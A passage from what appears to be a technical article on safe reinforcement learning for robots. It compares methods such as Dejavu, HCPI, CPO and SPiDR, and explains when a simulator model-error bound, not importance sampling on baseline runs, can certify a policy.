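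Dejavu earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but hardly improved its policy. It had to train its candidates on a small part of the real data, while Dejavu used about 4 million simulated steps for each candidate, so the difference doesn't show that Dejavu's test is better. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the budget. SPiDR was counted as using no real data, but the count leaves out the trials used to set its penalty weight, which were run in the stand-in for reality.

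### When only a model-error bound will do

Dejavu can't certify a new robot's first policy unless someone is willing to run that policy. If no safe policy exists, or nobody can collect real runs, the designer has to rely on what is known about the simulator. A model-error bound can then certify a policy before its first run, provided the error is small enough and the bound is credible.

Such a limit can come from physics or from testing single steps in an empty building, which is often safer than doing complete runs. Importance sampling needs complete runs of the baseline in the building where the candidate will work.

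A model-error bound is also the only one of the two that can cover actions the baseline never takes. If a warehouse robot has always avoided ramps, its recordings can't show what happens when it drives up one, but a well-tested model of its motors and tyres might predict it.
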